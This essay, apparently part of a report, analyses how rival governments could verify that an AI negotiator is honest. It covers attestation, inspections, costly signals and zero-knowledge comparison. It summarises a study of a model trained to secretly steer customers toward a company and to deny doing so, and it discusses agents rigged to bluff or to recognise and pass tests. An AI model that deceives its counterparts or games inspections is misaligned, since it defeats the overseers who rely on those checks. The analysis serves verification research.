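Treaty talks can last for months, but many checks cover only a system's startup. An ordinary attestation shows what software the hardware launched. The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks an agent once, when a request first arrives, and does not repeat the check at set intervals. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes extending attestation to what an agent does while it runs, by testing its actions against limits that follow from its authorised task. Such a system could show that the AI negotiator had made no offer outside its mandate, but not that its statements were true.

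Jin and colleagues' system comes closer to what the delegate needs, because it produces a new attestation for every message. Each one covers both the delegate's message and the reply, so the ministry can't attach an old attestation to a new conversation. But the hardware measures only the public program, not the private agent, which loads afterwards. The delegate could notice a new briefing halfway through the talks only if the public program added the briefing's hash to every document it signs.

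Some changes to an AI negotiator's briefing are legitimate, because rain falls, forecasts improve and cabinets change their minds. If the briefing were frozen, the negotiator would soon make honest errors. The two governments could allow updates and record the hash and date of each, but the dates alone can reveal information. If the upstream ministry replaces the briefing the morning after the delegate offers to share the cost of a new dam, the delegate will guess that the limit has changed. The ministry could avoid this by issuing a newly sealed briefing every Monday, whether or not its contents had changed.

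A model's behaviour can also change while every hash stays the same, because it depends on the conversation so far. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny this when asked. The model behaved normally with users on the free plan. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers. When free users asked the same question, the model gave the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of these, no more than its rate of false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role with free users, may not have "believed" that it had the hidden goal. Inspectors who tested the model only in that role would have found nothing wrong.

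An AI negotiator could pass every test before the talks and still start to bluff in the final week, when a deadline is close and the conversation is hundreds of messages long. Before each important session, inspectors could check for this by loading the conversation so far into a copy of the system, giving the copy a made-up negotiating limit, and testing whether it bluffs about that limit.

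## Would a rival state believe the proof?

Suppose the upstream government lets inspectors run tests like these, and its AI negotiator passes them all. The downstream ministry still has to decide how much to trust the results. The upstream government wants to be believed, and it chose the model, owns the building where the inspectors worked and knew they were coming.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence states use to judge each other into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or gesture, such as a diplomatic note, that a deceiver can send as easily as an honest government. An index is evidence that observers think is hard to fake, because faking it would cost too much money or because it is "too integral" to the state, as *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International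 Politics* puts it.

A government's claim that its negotiator is honest is a signal. A satellite photograph of a full reservoir is close to an index, since no government can fill a reservoir just to have it photographed. An inspected AI falls somewhere between the two. Testing its weights provides evidence beyond the government's word, but the government chose those weights and can train an agent to pass any test it knows about. A test result is most like an index when the government could not prepare for the test, and becomes more like a signal as the government learns what the inspectors look for.

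An index also has to convince the observer. Upstream engineers may be sure that nobody could fake their evidence, but that evidence won't persuade a downstream minister who suspects they have found a way to fake it.

### How much is a pass worth?

How much a passed inspection should reassure a rival state depends on how much that state trusted the agent beforehand. Suppose an honest agent always passes, and a rigged one, built to lie when its government wants, passes 40% of the time. If the downstream ministry starts out 50% confident that the agent is honest, then out of 100 such agents, 50 honest ones and 20 rigged ones would pass, so its confidence should rise to about 71%. If it starts at 20%, 20 honest agents and 32 rigged ones would pass, so its confidence should rise only to about 38%, and it should still think the agent is probably rigged.

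More tests help if each one gives a rigged agent a fresh chance of failing. But an agent that has learned to recognise one kind of test may pass every test of that kind, and the host may have tampered with the inspection. The last two rows of the table assume a 50% chance that a government that sends a rigged agent has also rigged the inspection so that any agent would pass.

| Evidence | Ministry starts at 50% | Ministry starts at 20% |
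|---|---|---|
| One pass | 71% | 38% |
| Four passes in independent tests | 98% | 91% |
| One pass, inspection possibly rigged | 59% | 26% |
| Any number of passes, inspection possibly rigged | At most 67% | At most 33% |

In the last row, further tests hardly help, because a rigged inspection passes the agent every time. A ministry this suspicious needs a reason to trust the equipment before more results can persuade it.

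### Costs that a liar would also pay

Governments sometimes try to overcome suspicion with costly signals. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty that the leader will suffer only for failing to follow through. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to Schelling, who was looking for a way to make American threats to defend distant interests believable.

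Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied both ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due later, such as the cost of verifying AI systems year after year. Reducible costs come at the start, but the government can recover them depending on what it does next.

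An expensive secure data centre for the upstream government's negotiator would do little to make the government's red line believable, even though the cost would be sunk. If the government's true limit is 30 cubic metres of water a second, it gains almost nothing when its rival accepts 30, because it barely prefers that deal to no deal. If its true limit is 40 and it is bluffing, it saves 10 cubic metres a second. A bluffing government would therefore pay more for the data centre than an honest one. The spending is better evidence if the government can recover it only through many years of honest dealing, but the delegate would have to know that.

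*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) found the same problem with a much larger promise. It asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival if AI gave it overwhelming power. A country that meant to break this promise would gain the most from being trusted until it was strong enough, so it would accept any sunk or instalment cost that an honest country would.

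The cost has to fall only on liars. A foreign minister's public promise to pay for any false statement does this, but Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish leaders for breaking their word to an adversary when their own country benefits. They consider reducible costs more promising and suggest escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the country keeps its promise.

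In the river example, the deposit would have to be at least 6, for the same reason that a caught liar would have to repay at least twice what it gained. Deciding when to return the deposit is harder. If the third party returns it on a fixed date, the government can wait until the next day to cheat. The two governments could agree to release it only once they have opened the negotiator's sealed briefing, but that could tie up the money for years. Patell and Guest propose depositing something the owner can keep using, such as AI chips in another country's data centre. The owner would run its software on them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the owner broke its promise.

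Patell and Guest also point out that a country's intentions change when its leaders are replaced or change their minds. Most models of signalling assume that intentions stay fixed. An inspection in March may show that the current cabinet sent an honest agent, but an election in April can put a different cabinet in charge of the agent. Diplomats could renew their assurances after each change, though the ministry would also want to inspect the agent again.

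### Why an honest government might refuse inspectors

Inspectors who look closely enough to catch a liar may also see things that an honest government has good reason to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, a deal requires monitoring that reveals enough for the monitored state to expect to be caught if it cheats, but not so much that the other side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements, so no deal is possible.

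Suppose each day of inspection has a 20% chance of exposing a rigged agent and a 5% chance of revealing the upstream government's negotiating limit. If the downstream ministry needs at least a one-in-three chance of catching a rigged agent, two days are enough, and the chance of revealing the limit is about 10%. If it needs an 80% chance, the inspection takes eight days, and the chance of revealing the limit rises to about a third. An upstream government that will accept at most a 10% risk can agree to the short inspection but has to refuse the long one, even if its agent isn't rigged.

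Inspection could expose other secrets besides the limit. The negotiator's files might quote an intercepted message from the downstream ministry, which would reveal to the inspectors that their government's messages were being read. A rival that obtained the weights could rehearse against a copy of the negotiator until it found arguments that worked. The same model may also sort intelligence reports or plan trade policy elsewhere in the government. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma for arms control, in which states want to curb competition over a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder when few other secrets are stored with what the inspectors need to see, which is an argument for running the negotiator on a dedicated machine.

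A rival can easily misread a refusal to be inspected, as the United States did with Iraq before the 2003 war. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. He had good reason to fear inspectors, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

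A downstream ministry could make the same mistake about a government that refused inspection only to protect its negotiating limit. If dishonest governments refuse 90% of the time and honest ones refuse half the time, a refusal should lower the ministry's confidence that the government is honest from 50% to about 36%, which is some evidence of dishonesty but far from proof.

Governments with weak positions have particular reason to keep inspectors out. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed to limit land and air forces, partly because they would have shown France how poorly prepared Britain was to honour its guarantee of French security. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. An honesty agreement on the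 river could likewise begin with reservoir levels, which satellites can check without anyone inspecting the AI negotiator, and leave red lines for later.

Sometimes negotiators can redesign an inspection so that it reveals less. In the 1980s, while discussing a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles with the Soviet Union, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Both governments came to regard the remaining risk as small and signed the treaty in 1987. A program that compares each outgoing message with a sealed limit takes the same approach, because it checks what leaves the building without anyone having to search inside.

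### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Inspectors face an extreme version of this problem when they try to confirm that a nuclear warhead is real before a country dismantles it. The host cannot let them see the design. The host fears that an instrument brought by the inspectors will record secrets, and the inspectors fear that one supplied by the host will pass an empty box. One older solution is an information barrier, which is a set of electronics that measures the warhead and displays only "pass" or "fail", but whichever side builds the electronics, the other still has to trust them.

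Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to compare two warheads without ever recording the secret. A version with radiographic film, following the account in *ZKPs* (2020), could work like this:

1. The host privately makes two films, each carrying a negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce, and seals them in boxes.
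2. The inspectors choose at random which film goes behind a reference warhead and which goes behind the one they are testing.
3. The host passes radiation through both warheads onto the films. A genuine warhead adds exactly what the negative lacks, so its film comes out a uniform grey.
4. The inspectors look at the two films. If both are plain grey, the warheads match, and the films contain no picture of either.

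A host with a fake warhead could prepare a film that matched the fake. But half the time the inspectors would put that film behind the reference warhead, and a pattern would appear. A fake therefore has at most an even chance of passing one round, and less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) turned the idea into a physical system.

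The method shows only that two objects are the same, so the inspectors still need a reference warhead that they believe is real. They could pick one at random from missiles on active duty. Such a warhead is an index, in Jervis's terms, because a country that relies on its missiles for defence is unlikely to arm them with fakes.

Comparing two copies of an AI model is far easier than comparing two warheads, because inspectors can compare the copies' hashes. The two governments must agree on how to calculate the hash, and each may suspect that the other's preferred method has a hidden weakness. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which designs a system for tracking warheads, addresses this by combining hash functions so that both sides can trust the result. Its prototype includes GOST, a Russian standard. The system has run only in simulation so far, but the same method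 would work for a file of model weights.

The reference object is the harder part to copy. A country needs its own warheads to be real, but a ministry may not need its AI negotiator to be honest with rivals, and could gain from a dishonest one. The nearest equivalent to a missile on active duty might be a version that the upstream government already uses in talks with its closest allies, whom it would least like to deceive. But how that version treats allies would be only weak evidence of how it treats a rival.

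### Designs that both sides can check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. It considers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and divides the checking into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country has described its declared uses of AI accurately, that those uses follow the rules, that its known data centres are not being used for anything undeclared, and that it has no hidden data centres.

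For a single AI negotiator, the downstream delegate mainly needs the first two. The upstream government can run any other AI systems it likes, as long as all its official statements in the talks come from the inspected one. The delegate also avoids one of the largest costs in Baker and colleagues' analysis. They estimate that replacing 4 million advanced chips with more secure ones could cost $120 billion. A negotiator might need only a few machines, which the two governments could afford to build specially.

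The small scale has disadvantages too. Power meters could reveal a large secret project but not one altered negotiator, and a plot involving five people is less likely to produce a whistleblower than one involving hundreds.

**Joint construction.** Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides agree on monitoring devices that are as simple as possible, publish the designs, and perhaps develop them together. Each side would then scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. The two river states could build the negotiator's computer this way. But checking that a finished chip matches its published design is an unsolved research problem, so a manufacturer might hide a change that neither government's engineers would find.

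**Random selection.** The upstream government could deliver ten identical machines, each loaded with the model and a made-up limit. The delegate would choose one at random for the talks, and inspectors would take the other nine apart. If the government had rigged just one machine, that machine would have a 10% chance of being chosen and the inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching it, assuming they could recognise the tampering. If it had rigged two or more, they would always find at least one. The government would load the real limit into the chosen machine only after the draw, so somebody would still have to watch that step.

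The machine could sit in a neutral place, such as the river commission's building or a third country. Coe and Vaynman note that a trusted third party could in principle end the conflict between transparency and security, because it would see everything and report only whether the state had complied. But each side may fear that the third party is biased or that the other side's spies have infiltrated it, as American spies reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

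Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement that relies less on anyone being neutral. The inspecting side supplies, guards and operates the computers, while the side with secrets controls what leaves the room by searching people at the door, blocking radio signals and limiting how much data can go out. The downstream ministry would then know that nobody had altered the hardware, and the upstream government would know that its limit could leave the room only through the negotiator's messages.

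**Reciprocal adoption.** If both governments use the same design for their negotiators, neither can dismiss it as the other's trick, and both have a reason to look for flaws before they sign. But a government that discovers a flaw later can keep quiet and exploit it. Reciprocal checks also depend on the relationship they are meant to support. As the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The downstream ministry could similarly lose access to the upstream negotiator during a crisis, when it most needs to know whether to believe the negotiator.

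These designs can reinforce one another, and Baker and colleagues propose up to six largely independent layers of checks, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. If three independent checks each pass 40% of rigged agents, only 6.4% will pass all three. A ministry that started out 20% confident that an agent was not rigged would be about 80% confident after the agent passed all three checks.

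Some honest agents will fail a real inspection, so the two governments should agree beforehand on what happens after an unclear result. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific problem, and only later demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause or partial penalties. In the river talks, the delegate might keep negotiating but treat red lines as unproven until the inspectors finish.

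### What an imperfect inspection gains and loses

An inspection can be worth having even if most of the agents that pass it are rigged. Suppose the suspicious delegate, who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the agent is honest, is told the red line is 30. If the agent is honest, 30 is the true limit, but if it is rigged, the true limit is 40. If the talks fail, the downstream state gets nothing. Accepting 30 gets the state 30 for certain, while insisting on 40 gives it an 80% chance of 40, for an average of 32. Without an inspection, the delegate should therefore insist on 40, and one time in five this will wreck talks with an honest government.

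Suppose the delegate can use the inspection that passes 40% of rigged agents. If the agent fails, the delegate insists on 40 and gets it. If the agent passes, the delegate's confidence rises to 38%, and accepting 30 becomes the better choice. The downstream state then averages 34.8, and the talks never collapse. The delegate is still fooled in almost a third of all cases, but the inspection reduces its doubt enough to change its decision. Patell and Guest make a similar point about war, arguing that reassurance need not remove an adversary's fear if it keeps that fear below the level at which the adversary would attack.

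An imperfect inspection may also deter governments from sending rigged agents. In the river example, the upstream government loses 9 if it is permanently distrusted. If getting caught with a rigged agent brings that penalty, and the inspection catches 60% of rigged agents, the expected loss from sending one is 5.4. That is well above the gain of 3 from a lie, even if the lie would never have leaked. Coe and Vaynman likewise find that monitoring never has to be perfect if it gives away nothing else of military value. But this deterrent comes from reputation, so it would not restrain a government that expects no further dealings.

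The delegate may overestimate how well the inspection works. If rigged agents pass every time, a delegate who trusts the result always accepts 30, which is worse than the 32 available without an inspection. With these figures, the inspection helps only if it catches more than a quarter of rigged agents. Baker and colleagues warn that a system of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will look for that part. If inspectors can check the weights but not the briefing, a dishonest government will falsify the briefing. The certificate would be accurate about the weights, but the delegate might read it as a guarantee that the stated red line is real.

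A trusted inspection also gives governments a new reason to cheat. When the delegate was going to insist on 40 cubic metres a second anyway, the upstream government gained nothing from a false red line. Once the delegate will accept 30 from an agent that passes inspection, a rigged agent that passes saves the government 10. More governments may then try it, particularly those that expect no later dealings, and the delegate's starting estimate that 20% of agents are honest would be too high. If the true share fell below about 12%, the delegate should go back to insisting on 40 even when an agent passes.
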